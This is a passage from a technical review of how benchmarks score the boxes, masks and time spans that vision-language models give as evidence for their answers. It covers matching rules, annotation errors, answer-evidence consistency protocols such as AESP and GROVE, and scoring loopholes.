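This score can never fall when the model adds a box, because a new box can only raise a maximum or leave it unchanged. One-to-one matching avoids the problem by dividing by the larger of the two counts:

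One-to-one score = (sum of IoU over the matched pairs) / max(n, m)

Reid (2026), in *Moondream Segmentation*, grades masks in effectively this way, pairing them with the Hungarian algorithm and giving every unpaired mask a zero.

Suppose an image has two reference boxes, A and B. The model returns one box that overlaps A at 0.9 and another that overlaps B at 0.2. It then adds eight guesses, of which seven overlap neither reference box and one overlaps B at 0.7 by chance.

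| Output | Best overlap | One-to-one | F1 at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The good box only | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| The good box and the poor one | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Both, plus eight guesses | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.33 |

In the last row, both rules add 0.9 and 0.7 to get 1.6. The best-overlap rule divides this by the two references to get 0.8, while one-to-one matching divides it by the ten returned boxes to get 0.16. The lower score is the more accurate grade, because anyone using the model to find evidence would have to look through ten boxes, eight of them useless.

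The first two rows show a weakness of the one-to-one score. As long as the model has returned fewer boxes than there are references, another guess can't lower the score and may raise it. F1, by contrast, falls from 0.67 to 0.50 because it counts the poor box as an error. F1 is therefore better if every bad guess should lower the score.

Several hundred boxes can be enough to cover a whole image with guesses. Suppose an image is 1,000 by 1,000 pixels and every object in it fills a 100 by 100 square. In a 25 by 25 grid of boxes of that size, at least one box overlaps any such object at an IoU of at least 0.5, wherever the object is. A program could return those 625 boxes without looking at the image and be sure of a best-overlap score above 0.5. If the image had three objects, the program's one-to-one score would be below 0.005.

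Adding a second term, the average of each returned box's best overlap with any reference, penalizes boxes on empty background but not duplicates. *An LMM for Precisely Grounding Elements in Documents* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of five nearly identical boxes around a single reference. All five overlap the reference well, so both terms stay high. The paper's rule matches one box and subtracts a penalty of 4/5 for the other four, which leaves a score of 0.2.

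They also show how far the choice of rule can change a result. They trained one version of a document model with the penalty for extra boxes and one without, and the one without flooded the page with near-duplicates. On BBox-DocVQA, a benchmark that rewards only recall, the version without the penalty scored 72.0 and the version with it scored 51.2. On TRIG, which compares the total area of the returned boxes with the total area of the references, the version without the penalty scored 10.5 and the version with it scored 46.4.

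### Evidence in documents

The extent of an object in a photograph is usually clear, but the evidence for a number in a document could be the number itself, its row or the whole table. *DocAttriBench* (De Grandis, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2026) settles this by making the reference region a complete layout element, such as a paragraph, caption, list, table or picture. About half of the 10,550 reference boxes in its test set are paragraphs, while tables and pictures make up about 11% each.

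The convention has a large effect on scores. If a table has ten rows and five columns of equal size, a box drawn exactly around the one cell that contains the answer has an IoU of 0.02 with the table. That box would fail the benchmark, although a reader checking the answer might prefer it. The prompts for models without special training therefore include rules for boxing each type of element.

The benchmark contains 295,554 questions in total, far too many to annotate by hand. De Grandis and colleagues started from existing question sets and used a program to find the layout elements on each page. They then masked the elements one at a time and measured how much less probable the known answer became, using the perplexity of a model, which is low when the model gives a text high probability:

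Δ = log(perplexity with the element masked) − log(perplexity with the full page)

The element with the highest Δ becomes the reference. They discarded questions whose highest Δ was below 0.1, which means that masking the element lowered the typical probability of each word or word piece in the answer by less than about 10%. They also discarded questions where the second-highest Δ was too close to the highest, which happens when the same fact appears twice on a page.

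To check the result, three annotators marked the evidence for 100 questions from each source. On DocVQA, a set of scanned documents, 98.9% of the automatic boxes that passed the filter matched a human choice. That figure falls to 88.0% if items whose answers contain invented content count as errors, and the equivalent figure on LongDocURL, a set of long documents, is 74.6%. In a second test on InternVL2.5-8B, masking the chosen element lowered the average log-probability of the answer by 0.71, while masking a random area of the same size lowered it by 0.18. This is better evidence than a similar result for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which was used to help choose the elements.

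De Grandis and colleagues report box F1 at a threshold of 0.5. Most questions have one reference box, but models can return as many boxes as they like, so F1 is more suitable than simple accuracy. When one of n returned boxes matches a single reference, F1 is 2 / (n + 1), so it falls from 1 for one box to 0.67 for two and 0.5 for three.

They tested 15 general open models and one specialized model, but no proprietary ones. The table gives simple averages of the results for the seven sources in the test set. To count in the last column, a question must have both an answer score and a box F1 above 0.5.

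| Model | Answer accuracy | Box precision | Box recall | Box F1 | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.0 | 39.2 | 41.8 | 40.4 | 25.9 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 58.8 | 14.1 | 13.9 | 14.0 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 59.6 | 14.3 | 15.6 | 14.9 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 58.2 | 18.1 | 6.6 | 9.5 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 26.6 | 4.9 | 21.5 | 7.9 | 4.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned on DocAttriBench | 58.5 | 65.7 | 65.5 | 65.6 | 37.0 |

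Precision and recall together show whether a model returned too many boxes. Precision is the number of correct pairs divided by the number of returned boxes, and recall is the same number divided by the number of reference boxes, so recall divided by precision gives the number of returned boxes per reference box. For Qwen3-VL-32B the ratio is about 1.1, so extra boxes account for very little of its error, and most of its errors are boxes that don't match the evidence. De Grandis and colleagues reach the same conclusion for every model except Qwen3-VL-2B, which returned about 4.4 boxes per reference box. Even if the extra boxes weren't penalized, Qwen3-VL-2B would have found only about a fifth of the evidence.

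Qwen2.5-VL-7B looks like another exception. Its ratio is about 0.4, so it must have returned no box for many questions. When it did return a box, it was right slightly more often than the newer Qwen3-VL-8B.

Having to answer and locate at the same time accounts for only a small part of the difficulty. When the prompt supplied the correct answer and asked only for the box, Qwen3-VL-32B's F1 rose from 40.4% to 46.8%.

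A low F1 here can result from boxes of the wrong size as well as boxes in the wrong place. A box around one line of a ten-line paragraph has an IoU of about 0.1, so it fails just as a box around the wrong paragraph does. The fine-tuned model's box F1 is more than four times that of the original Qwen3-VL-8B, while its answer accuracy is slightly lower, which suggests that box size matters. The model probably learned what counts as an element as well as where to find evidence, but the scores can't separate the two.

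### Disagreement about the reference

DocAttriBench leaves out questions with more than one plausible location. Loison, Macé and colleagues (2026) kept such questions in *ViDoRe V3*, a benchmark of 26,000 document pages, and measured how much their annotators disagreed. They merged each annotator's boxes on a page into one zone and found a mean IoU of only 0.50 between different annotators' zones. The annotators usually agreed on the relevant content, but some marked it tightly and others included the surrounding text.

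Loison and colleagues therefore grade a model against each annotator separately and keep the highest score. They use a version of F1 that counts shared pixels instead of matched boxes. The annotators scored 0.60 against each other, while Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B scored 0.089 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.065. Disagreement about extent can't explain a gap this large, especially since the models were graded against their most favorable annotator. Much of the gap comes from missing boxes, as the models marked nothing on about three-fifths of the pages that annotators had marked.

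How strict a threshold can reasonably be depends on the subject:

- On screens of clinical software, where buttons have sharp edges, annotators for *MedSPOT* (2026) agreed at an IoU of 0.5 on every frame and at 0.75 on more than 98%.
- Experts boxing rip currents, which have no clear boundary, agreed at 0.5 on 98.3% of pairs in *RipBench* (2026), but at 0.75 on only 67.8%.

A model that drew rip currents exactly as one expert does would fail about a third of the time at a threshold of 0.75. The true disagreement between experts may be higher, because they only boxed images in which earlier reviewers had confirmed a current.

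A model can give a reasonable answer and still get an IoU of 0 if the description in the query fits several objects in the scene and the model picks a different one from the reference. *Think, Act, Build*, a 2026 paper on finding objects in 3D scans, reports that such ambiguous descriptions were the most common error in a manual check of 500 queries from two standard datasets.

### Missing and wrong annotations

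A correct box counts as an error if the annotator missed the object. Suppose a picture shows five birds but the annotator boxed only three. A model that boxes all five perfectly has a precision of 0.6 and an F1 of 0.75. A worse model that misses the same two birds as the annotator gets an F1 of 1.

Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, measured how often this could happen by re-annotating four standard datasets, with at least 11 people judging the class of each object. One of the four was COCO, the source of the images in RefCOCO. In its 5,000 validation images, they found 16,219 objects without a box, or 44% of the original number of boxes. Of the original boxes, 7,736 were badly placed, but only 254 had the wrong class. Most of the missing objects were small or uncertain. Only 2,685, or 7.3% of the original number of boxes, were at least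 40 pixels high and identified with high confidence. The new annotations are better, but experts found that they still miss between 4% and 12% of objects, depending on the dataset.

On KITTI, a dataset of street scenes, the average precision of the detector Grounding DINO rose from 29.2 with the original annotations to 39.4 with the new ones, probably because many detections counted as false positives were real objects. Average precision summarizes precision at different levels of recall. YOLOv8-L, which was trained on KITTI's original annotations, had its score fall from 74.7 to 26.7. KITTI is an extreme case because its creators deliberately left some regions unannotated. On COCO, most detectors' scores fell by about four or five points, and their ranking barely changed.

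The order may change, though. *RePOPE* (2025) corrected the COCO labels behind POPE, a test of whether models can tell if an object is present in an image, and the models' ranking by F1 changed substantially.

Chen and colleagues checked the validation and test sets of RefCOCO and two related datasets by hand. They found typos, phrases that didn't match the marked object, and inaccurate boxes.

| Dataset | Phrases checked | Faulty | CogVLM-Grounding, original | CogVLM-Grounding, faulty items removed |
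|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO | 21,586 | 14% | 92.4 | 94.6 |
| RefCOCO+ | 21,373 | 24% | 88.6 | 91.4 |
| RefCOCOg | 14,498 | 5% | 90.7 | 92.4 |

The gain is only two points, even though 14% of the dataset's items are faulty. Judging by the numbers, CogVLM-Grounding, an open model, passed about 79% of the faulty RefCOCO items anyway, since a typo or a slightly loose box often makes no difference at a threshold of 0.5. But the faulty items still account for about 38% of the errors counted against the model on RefCOCO. As a model improves, a larger share of its remaining recorded errors is likely to come from mistakes in the reference.

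Reference masks can also be inaccurate. Those in RefCOCO come from polygon outlines, which can be coarse at the edges and miss thin parts. Reid used several models to redraw the masks in the validation set and dropped 47% of the objects because the models couldn't produce a reliable mask. On the original set, SimpleSeg scored 80.9, Reid's own model Moondream 80.2, and a system combining Gemini 2.5 Pro with SAM3 75.5. On the cleaned set, Moondream scored 87.6, the Gemini system 86.7 and SimpleSeg 85.2. It is hard to say how much of the change comes from better outlines, since removing almost half the objects also changed the test, and the selection depended on the models' output.

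Errors on small objects also have little effect on these scores. The scores divide the total overlap across all images by the total combined area, so an object 200 pixels wide counts about 100 times as much as one 20 pixels wide.

Automatically generated references can be worse. De Grandis and colleagues inspected 100 items from Paper-VISA, a dataset in which a model wrote a question and answer for a highlighted part of a page. In 23 of them, the box didn't match the question and answer.

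The answers a grader marks wrong are a good place to look for faulty references. Penquitt and colleagues compared ways of finding annotation errors and got the best results by simply sorting a detector's unmatched boxes by confidence. On COCO, the best cut-off flagged about half of the known annotation errors, but only 38% of the flagged boxes were real errors, so someone still has to check each one.

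## Testing whether the marked regions support the answer

A program that grades an answer and its boxes can test whether the answer is right, whether the boxes are right, and whether the boxes support the answer the model gave. An output can pass the first two tests and fail the third. *Benchmarking Answer-Grounding Consistency in Remote Sensing Visual Question Answering*, from October 2026, gives the example of an aerial image with ten storage tanks, where a model answers "ten" but boxes nine. If all nine boxes are accurate, precision is 1, recall is 0.9 and F1 is 0.95, which would pass almost any threshold. But the boxes don't support the answer, because counting them gives nine.

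| Answer | Tanks boxed | Answer right? | Box F1 | Boxes support the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten | 10 | Yes | 1.00 | Yes |
| Ten | 9 | Yes | 0.95 | No |
| Nine | 9 | No | 0.95 | Yes |
| Nine | 10 | No | 1.00 | No |

Evidence support, in the last column, doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct, so it helps diagnose errors. In the third row, the model missed a tank but correctly counted the ones it found, while in the fourth it found every tank but miscounted them.

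### Rules for existence, counting and comparison

The paper's Answer-Evidence Support Protocol (AESP) turns this third test into a program with four steps.

1. Reduce the answer to yes, no or a whole number. If the reply isn't already in that form, a language model extracts the answer. An ambiguous or contradictory reply counts as unsupported.
2. Convert the model's boxes to pixels in the original image.
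3. Count the annotated objects of each class that the boxes cover. A box covers an object if it contains the center of the object's reference box. Each object counts once, however many boxes contain its center.
4. Apply the rule for the type of question.

In the table, n is the number of covered objects of the class in question, and n(A) and n(B) are the numbers for classes A and B.

| Question | Answer | The boxes support the answer if |
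|---|---|---|
| Is there a ship? | Yes | n ≥ 1 |
| Is there a ship? | No | n = 0 |
| How many airplanes are there? | k | n = k |
| Are there more A than B? | Yes | n(A) > n(B) |
| Are there more A than B? | No | n(A) ≤ n(B) |

The existence rule requires only one covered pedestrian, which solves the problem with the pedestrian question in RoadSceneVQA-G, where a correct "yes" with one perfect box failed.

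The counting rule is stricter than say-point consistency, which only compares the stated number with the number of boxes. Ten boxes on bare ground would be consistent with the answer "ten", but AESP rejects them because they cover no tanks. But the counting rule requires someone to annotate every object of the class.

The rules are weakest when the answer is no. An empty list of regions supports "no, there are no ships" even if the harbor is full of them. It also supports "no, there aren't more tennis courts than basketball courts", because zero is not more than zero. In these cases the rules can detect an answer that contradicts the marked regions, but not one produced without using the image.

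The protocol's benchmark, G-RSVQA, has 15,027 questions about aerial and satellite images: 8,592 on existence, 4,275 on counting and 2,160 on comparison. Answer accuracy is calculated on the full set. Support and box scores are calculated on 9,699 questions, leaving out the 5,328 existence questions whose correct answer is no, since those images contain nothing to box. All numbers in the table are percentages.

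| Model | Answer accuracy | Box F1 | Support, all answers | Support, correct answers | Correct and supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 77.47 | 15.26 | 80.11 | 94.35 | 63.76 |
| InternVL3-8B | 76.92 | 5.32 | 50.78 | 59.11 | 40.79 |
| GeoGround | 67.38 | 8.11 | 50.82 | 62.92 | 32.51 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.50 | 10.96 | 58.94 | 92.82 | 43.99 |
| GeoChat | 60.11 | 3.68 | 35.43 | 49.18 | 29.16 |
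| Kosmos-2 | 38.08 | 5.55 | 51.20 | 79.90 | 47.12 |
| Ferret-7B | 30.58 | 3.73 | 30.34 | 76.80 | 27.58 |

Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-8B are almost equally accurate, but Qwen3-VL-8B's boxes support its answers 80.11% of the time and InternVL3-8B's only 50.78%. The difference comes from existence questions (95.99% against 63.60%) and especially from counting questions (72.37% against 30.20%). The two models score about the same on comparison questions, probably because a model can miss several objects without changing which class has more.

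GeoChat has the highest share of unsupported correct answers, at 50.82%. This figure is a little unfair because GeoChat and GeoGround received separate requests for the answer and the boxes, and the second request didn't include the number that the boxes had to match. InternVL3-8B gave both in one reply, and 40.9% of its correct answers were still unsupported, which is better evidence of a real problem.

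Qwen3-VL-8B can support most of its answers despite a box F1 of 15% because support only requires a box to contain the object's center. F1 requires an IoU of at least 0.5, which is hard to reach on small objects seen from above. F1 also pools the boxes from all questions, so images with many objects dominate it.

A model can also have a high support score and still give many wrong answers. On existence questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's boxes supported its answer 97.49% of the time, but the answer was both correct and supported only 64.55% of the time. The correct answer to every question in this subset is "yes", so the difference of about 33 percentage points must come from incorrect "no" answers where no box covered the target.

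Excluding questions whose answer is no hides another kind of error. Based on the published percentages, Kosmos-2 correctly answered about 5,720 of the 9,699 remaining questions and about 5,722 of all 15,027. It therefore got almost none of the 5,328 excluded questions right, and apparently answers yes whatever the image shows. InternVL3-8B got about 91% of the excluded questions right, yet its support score is slightly lower than that of Kosmos-2.

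The coverage rule also has a loophole. A single box around the whole image contains the center of every object, so the covered count equals the true count for every class. Every correct answer would then pass and every wrong one would fail, so the support score would equal answer accuracy even though the box doesn't show where to look. A model could also benefit without deliberate cheating, for example by drawing one loose box around a row of tanks. Box F1 would expose this because the box's IoU with each tank is tiny. Letting each box cover at most one object would fix most counting questions, but a "yes" to "Is there a ship?" would still pass with a box around the whole harbor unless the rule set a minimum IoU.

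### Combining the answer and the region in one score

The simplest joint score is the share of items on which the answer and the region are both right. The two separate accuracies don't determine this score. If a model gets 60% of answers and 60% of boxes right, both could be right on anywhere from 20% to 60% of the items.

*Grounded Chain-of-Thought for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a related measure on MM-GCoT, a benchmark with 994 test questions about photographs. A box counts as right if its IoU with the reference is above 0.5.

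Consistency = both right / (both right + only the answer right + only the box right)

The formula leaves out items on which the box and the answer are both wrong. A model that got both right on 10 items out of 100 and both wrong on the other 90 would have a consistency of 100% but a joint score of 10%. In some of the omitted items, the box may still support the answer. For example, if a model boxes the wrong plate and correctly reports that plate's color, the answer matches the box, but both count as wrong.

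The joint score can be recovered from the published figures. If A is the share of right answers, G the share of right boxes and J the share of items with both right, the denominator of the formula is A + G − J. With C for consistency, this gives

J = C × (A + G) / (1 + C)

The table applies this to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the most consistent of the 12 models when they answered before drawing the box. The last column is A times G, which is how often both would be right if the two were independent.

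| Question type | Answer right (%) | Box right (%) | Consistency (%) | Both right (%) | Both right if unrelated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute, such as a color | 73.6 | 72.5 | 59.8 | 54.7 | 53.4 |
| Judgment, yes or no | 87.9 | 56.3 | 51.5 | 49.0 | 49.5 |
| Object, naming the thing | 57.8 | 64.1 | 59.1 | 45.3 | 37.0 |

On the first two question types, the model was about as likely to answer correctly with a wrong box as with a right one. A right box made a right answer noticeably more likely only on object questions. This makes sense because naming an object usually requires finding it, while "yes" or a common color is easier to guess. A joint score is therefore easier to interpret when reported alongside the product of the two accuracies.

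Wu and colleagues also tried asking for the box before the answer. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the share of correct boxes rose from 39.6% to 75.4%, but the share of correct answers fell from 74.8% to 9.6%, and to only 0.3% on object questions. They report that some models didn't follow the required format under this prompt, which seems to explain such low scores. The 72B model was less consistent than the 7B model under both prompts, but it is hard to conclude much about model size from this, because changing the prompt nearly doubled the larger model's box accuracy.

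These joint scores also treat a box with an IoU of 0.49 like a box on the wrong side of the image. VISTAQA, the May 2026 benchmark that includes the stained-glass windows, uses a score called GROVE that gives partial credit. It has two parts:

- The answer score is 1 if a model judge accepts the answer and 0 if not.
- The mask score is the one-to-one score applied to masks. As before, an empty output scores 1 if there is nothing to mark.

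The program raises any score below 0.1 to 0.1 and takes the geometric mean of the two:

GROVE = √(max(answer score, 0.1) × max(mask score, 0.1))

Suppose an image has three reference masks, and a model predicts four, three of which match a reference at an IoU of 0.8.

- The matched IoUs add up to 3 × 0.8 = 2.4.
- Dividing by 4, the larger count, gives a mask score of 0.6.
- If the answer is right, GROVE is √(1 × 0.6) ≈ 0.77.
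- If the answer is wrong, GROVE is √(0.1 × 0.6) ≈ 0.24.

A mask over the whole image would satisfy AESP but scores poorly here because its IoU with any small object is close to zero.

The floor of 0.1 preserves some credit for a good mask when the answer is wrong, and it makes 10 out of 100 the lowest possible score. An item with one part perfect and the other completely wrong gets 31.6. Nasr Azadani and colleagues tested 14 systems, and the best, GPT-5.4 Thinking paired with SAM3, scored 45.53. With a floor of 0.01 the same system scores 35.86, so the score shouldn't be read as a percentage correct. The ranking of the 14 systems was the same with floors of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and when the researchers replaced the geometric mean with a harmonic mean or a plain product.

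About 27% of the questions (314) refer to something that isn't in the image. The correct response is to say so and return no mask. These questions need separate scores because they are easy to exploit. Under the formula, a program that always replied that the object isn't there and marked nothing would get 100 on each of these questions and 10 on each of the other 843, averaging 34.4. That would beat all nine of the tested models that specialize in marking regions, the best of which, VRT-RL, scored 29.02.

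| System | Absent: answer | Absent: mask | Absent: GROVE | Present: answer | Present: mask | Present: GROVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking + SAM3 | 39.17 | 67.20 | 47.89 | 69.16 | 32.59 | 44.65 |
| GPT-5.4 + SAM3 | 25.16 | 55.73 | 36.72 | 64.06 | 33.12 | 43.28 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B + SAM3 | 55.73 | 70.70 | 60.72 | 52.19 | 28.44 | 36.81 |
| Gemini 3 + SAM3 | 40.76 | 92.04 | 56.14 | 70.34 | 13.75 | 33.48 |
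| Sa2VA-8B | 7.32 | 0.00 | 11.58 | 37.13 | 28.84 | 31.01 |

Sa2VA-8B drew a mask for every absent object. Gemini 3 with SAM3 almost never did, but its very low mask score on the other questions suggests that it often returned no mask when it should have. Its results show why a joint score has to be calculated item by item. It had the highest answer accuracy of the 14 systems (62.32%) and a respectable average mask score (34.99), but its answers were mostly right on the questions where its masks were poor. When the object was absent, its empty masks were mostly correct but its answers were often wrong. Its GROVE score of 39.63 was the lowest of the five systems that used SAM3.

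An empty mask is weak evidence that a system has detected that the object is absent. Across all systems, 14.7% of responses to these questions said the object was absent and left the mask empty, while 21.8% left it empty but gave a wrong answer. The small Qwen3-VL-4B detected absent objects more often than either version of GPT-5.4, though it was clearly worse at answering questions about objects that were present.

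The answer half of GROVE still depends on a model judge. To test it, Nasr Azadani and colleagues had people grade 250 responses. Exact text match agreed with them on 52.0% of the responses, but its F1 was 0, which means it accepted none of the answers that people considered correct. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0 for exact match, 0.840 for Qwen2.5-14B, the judge the benchmark uses, and 0.864 for GPT-5.4. Both model judges could compare each response with a stored answer, which is much easier than the reference-free judging that explanations disrupted in JUPE.

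AESP mostly avoids this difficulty by asking only for yes, no or a number. Its language model only has to extract the answer from each reply, which it did correctly for 98.5% of 400 replies. When such narrow questions are enough for a benchmark, grading requires much less judgment about wording.

### Time spans as evidence in video

For a question about a video, the evidence can be a time span instead of a region. *Can I Trust Your Answer?* (Xiao, Yao and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early benchmark of this kind, NExT-GQA, which adds 10,531 annotated spans to existing questions about why or when something happens. The best model at the time answered 69% of the questions correctly, but it pointed to the right moment for only 16% of its correct answers. People answered 93% correctly and could point to the right moment for 82%. Many of the questions can be answered from language alone, since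 a model that never saw the videos correctly answered 66% of the questions that a model with access to them got right.

Xiao and colleagues wanted any moment that shows the answer to count, even if the annotated span is longer. They therefore used intersection over prediction (IoP):

IoP = length of the overlap / length of the predicted span

If the reference runs from second 10 to second 17 and the model gives seconds 12 to 13, IoP is 1, while IoU is only 0.14. This bias is the opposite of AESP's. A span that covers the whole video usually fails, but a very short one passes if it lands anywhere inside the reference. The annotated spans take up about a fifth of each video on average, so the 16% above is no better than placing very short spans at random, which would pass roughly a fifth of the time.

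Later work mostly reports the share of questions with a right answer and an IoP of at least 0.5, which is the main measure in *What You Ask is What You Ground* (2026). *Chain-of-Glimpse* (2026) reached 32.1% on this measure on NExT-GQA. *What You Ask is What You Ground* also uses the STAR dataset, where the reference takes up about 40% of the video. Short random guesses would pass about twice as often on STAR as on NExT-GQA, so the same score means less. *TOGA* (2025) replaces multiple choice with free-text answers, so it again needs a language model to judge them.

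*EG-VQA* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) requires a model to support its answer with time spans and a description of what happens in each. Its 11,838 questions have an average of 2.27 such pieces of evidence each. The grading program matches a predicted piece to a reference only if their times overlap enough and their descriptions are similar enough, and it uses each piece at most once. GPT-5.6 Luna got a joint score of 6.81 for answer and evidence. People got only 33.81 on this strict test, so the model's score is best compared with theirs rather than with 100. Requiring descriptions catches a model that gives a plausible time without correctly describing what happened, but comparing them means judging whether two texts have the same meaning, which is the problem that boxes and time spans were supposed to avoid.

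### Checks that need less annotation

All of these scores need reference regions or spans from people or existing datasets. One way to avoid this is to crop the region a model has marked and test whether another model can answer the question from it. *SciEGQA* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) did this with 1,623 questions about 80 scientific papers.

1. The tested model gets the question and the pages that contain the evidence, and returns boxes.
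2. A program cuts out the boxed regions.
3. A fixed model, Qwen3.5-27B, gets the question and the cut-outs but not the rest of the page.
4. Five language models vote on whether its answer matches the stored one. Their majority agreed with human graders on 92.0% of 200 answers.

The check needs a stored answer but no reference boxes. Since every system uses the same answering model, differences in score come from the boxes.

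SciEGQA also has reference boxes, so Yu and colleagues could compare the two ways of grading. Across 14 models, mean IoU and the accuracy of answers from the cut-outs had a correlation of 0.98, but much of this comes from the wide range in model quality. InternVL3-38B had a mean IoU of 5.2% and an accuracy of 5.1%, while the best models had about 39% and 50%. Among the seven models with a mean IoU above 30%, the correlation calculated from the published figures is about 0.75. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL-32B had nearly the same mean IoU (31.6% and 31.5%), but their accuracies were 41.2% and 46.5%. Grading answers from the cut-outs can separate good models from bad ones without reference boxes, but it is less reliable for ranking similar models.

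It is also too noisy to grade individual items. Given the reference regions, Qwen3.5-27B answered only 77.02% of the questions correctly, so a model with perfect boxes would fail on 23% of them. The best accuracy with predicted boxes was 52.80%, from a model fine-tuned on the dataset's training questions.

Large boxes can also inflate scores on this check. Given the full evidence pages, Qwen3.5-27B answered 69.69% of the questions correctly, so a model that drew a box around the whole of every page would beat every model in the study by about 17 points. Anyone who uses this check should limit the area of the boxes, or at least report it.

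Step 4 compares the fixed model's answer with the stored answer, so the check measures whether a region leads to the right answer. Comparing it with the tested model's own answer instead would come closer to measuring whether the region supports that answer, and would need no annotation. The first and third rows of the storage-tank table would then pass, provided the fixed model counts correctly.

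A second approach checks the reasoning a model writes before its answer. In *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) prompted models to reason in steps about videos and navigation tasks. A scoring program extracts the objects, actions and spatial relations in each step and finds the frames the step refers to. An object detector, a tracker and an action recognizer then check each claim against those frames. A step's score is the fraction of its claims they confirm, and a model's score is the average over its steps.

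In one example, a model correctly answered "Red" but wrote in an intermediate step that a person was crossing the street, when the person was only walking. Grading only the final answer would miss this error. Two annotators checked the automatic labels on 120 steps and agreed with 86% of them. The program couldn't verify 14.2% of steps, mostly because the claims were too abstract or something blocked the view, and it leaves these out of the score. A model could therefore avoid some penalties by being vague, although counting these steps as unsupported barely changed the ranking of the eight models.

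Reasoning assembled from random objects, relations and times scored about 18%. On STAR, the eight models scored between 48.2% and 71.8%, with GPT-4o the highest, and two human experts scored 91.4% on 25 examples. Models with higher scores also lost less accuracy on unfamiliar data (r = 0.83), but the 24 points in this correlation come from eight models, so they aren't independent.

A harder test altered real reasoning by swapping left and right, exchanging objects and reversing the order of events. GPT-4V's score fell from 68.3% to 29.4%, which was still 11 points above the score for random reasoning. Some claims may have stayed true after the changes, and the detectors may have wrongly confirmed others. A detector with a vocabulary of 80 object classes can more easily confirm that a car is present than identify which car the reasoning refers to.

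## What a correct box leaves unchecked

A model can draw a perfect box and still give the wrong answer. *Perceive-to-Reason* (2026) tested a small model on V*, a benchmark of 191 questions about fine details in large photographs. The model answered 93.7% of the questions correctly when given the reference boxes and 93.2% when using its own, a difference of one question. About 12 answers were wrong even with the reference boxes, so better localization could not have fixed them.

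### Misread attributes

The simplest such error is to find the right object but get its color or material wrong. On MIMO-Bench, Mundra and colleagues had the six models locate a target, by picking its marked box or writing its coordinates, and answer a question about it in the same reply. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, split by whether the model found the right object.

| Model | Right box picked | Wrong box picked | Right coordinates | Wrong coordinates |
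|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-14B | 53.3 | 42.3 | 58.7 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 47.6 | 40.8 | 59.4 | 44.1 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 46.3 | 29.1 | 48.8 | 40.5 |
| InternVL3-8B | 45.7 | 44.0 | 53.2 | 48.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 36.1 | 32.8 | 41.0 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.8 | 31.4 | 44.5 | 36.6 |

When models picked the right box, they answered correctly only 34.8% to 53.3% of the time. Always giving the most common answer scores 34.3% on the benchmark, while people score between 86% and 89%. The results for coordinates are a little better, but they come from far fewer cases, because the models located the target only 4.7% to 24.4% of the time.

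Some of the right picks were lucky guesses. If a model picks correctly half the time from four boxes, up to a third of its right picks could be guesses. But luck doesn't explain most of the wrong answers, because no model scored above about 65% even when Mundra and colleagues marked the target for it.

Some attributes are much harder than others. Models gave the wrong type of pillow 26.2% of the time but the wrong color 78.0% of the time, possibly because neighboring pillows are often the same type, so a model that looks at the wrong one can still get the type right.

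To catch a misread color, the program needs a stored value to compare with the answer, so a second box wouldn't help. For printed text, it helps to have the model also transcribe the words inside its box, because a program can compare the transcript with the annotated text character by character. If the transcript is right and the answer is wrong, the model made the error after reading the text.

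### Relations, sums and inferences

A model can also locate two objects correctly and get the relation between them wrong, as with VISTAQA's accurately marked blue vehicle. Boxes for both objects are enough to check "left of". Checking "ahead of the truck" is harder because it requires each vehicle's distance from the camera and the direction the truck faces, since a vehicle ahead of an oncoming truck is closer to the camera than the truck is. The model would have to output depth and a heading, and someone would have to supply reference values for both.

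Even two perfect boxes may not cover the part of the image that a model used to judge the relation between the boxed objects. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined this with simple images of colored squares, swapping parts of a model's internal representation of one image for parts from another. Swapping only the parts that corresponded to the squares didn't reliably change the model's answer about their order. The information about left and right was spread across strips of the image that included the background.

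Faulty arithmetic is easier to catch. The counting rule already rejects an answer of nine tanks given with ten correct boxes. For longer calculations, the model can output its intermediate numbers, and a program can redo the sum. MIMO-Bench allows a similar check because it has questions about both the number of pillows in a room and the number on each piece of furniture. The total matched the sum of the parts in 3.8% to 72.7% of cases, depending on the model. Each number came from a separate question, so a mismatch may come from inconsistent counting rather than bad addition. A program can detect either kind of mismatch without annotation.

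Other inferences are harder to recompute. In *Faithful Grounded Visual Reasoning via Learned Proxy-Tokens* (2026), a model that wrote its boxes as coordinates answered correctly in about 78% of the cases where its reasoning steps were correct. In the remaining cases, a program could find the faulty last step only if the question came with an explicit rule, such as "choose the cheapest item", to apply to the model's intermediate values.

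### Absence, cause and mood

When a model claims that an object is absent, there is nothing to box, and the model can return an empty list without searching the image. On MIMO-Bench questions whose correct count was zero, models answered zero a third of the time and overcounted by 1.08 objects on average. Mundra and colleagues think the models often counted similar-looking objects. The published fractions for these questions are all multiples of 1/36, so the results may come from only two or three questions.

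To support the answer "there are no striped pillows", a list of near misses would be more informative than an empty list. The model could box every pillow and label its pattern. With complete annotations, a program could then check whether the model had skipped or mislabeled any. This wouldn't help if the room had no pillows, because the list would still be empty.

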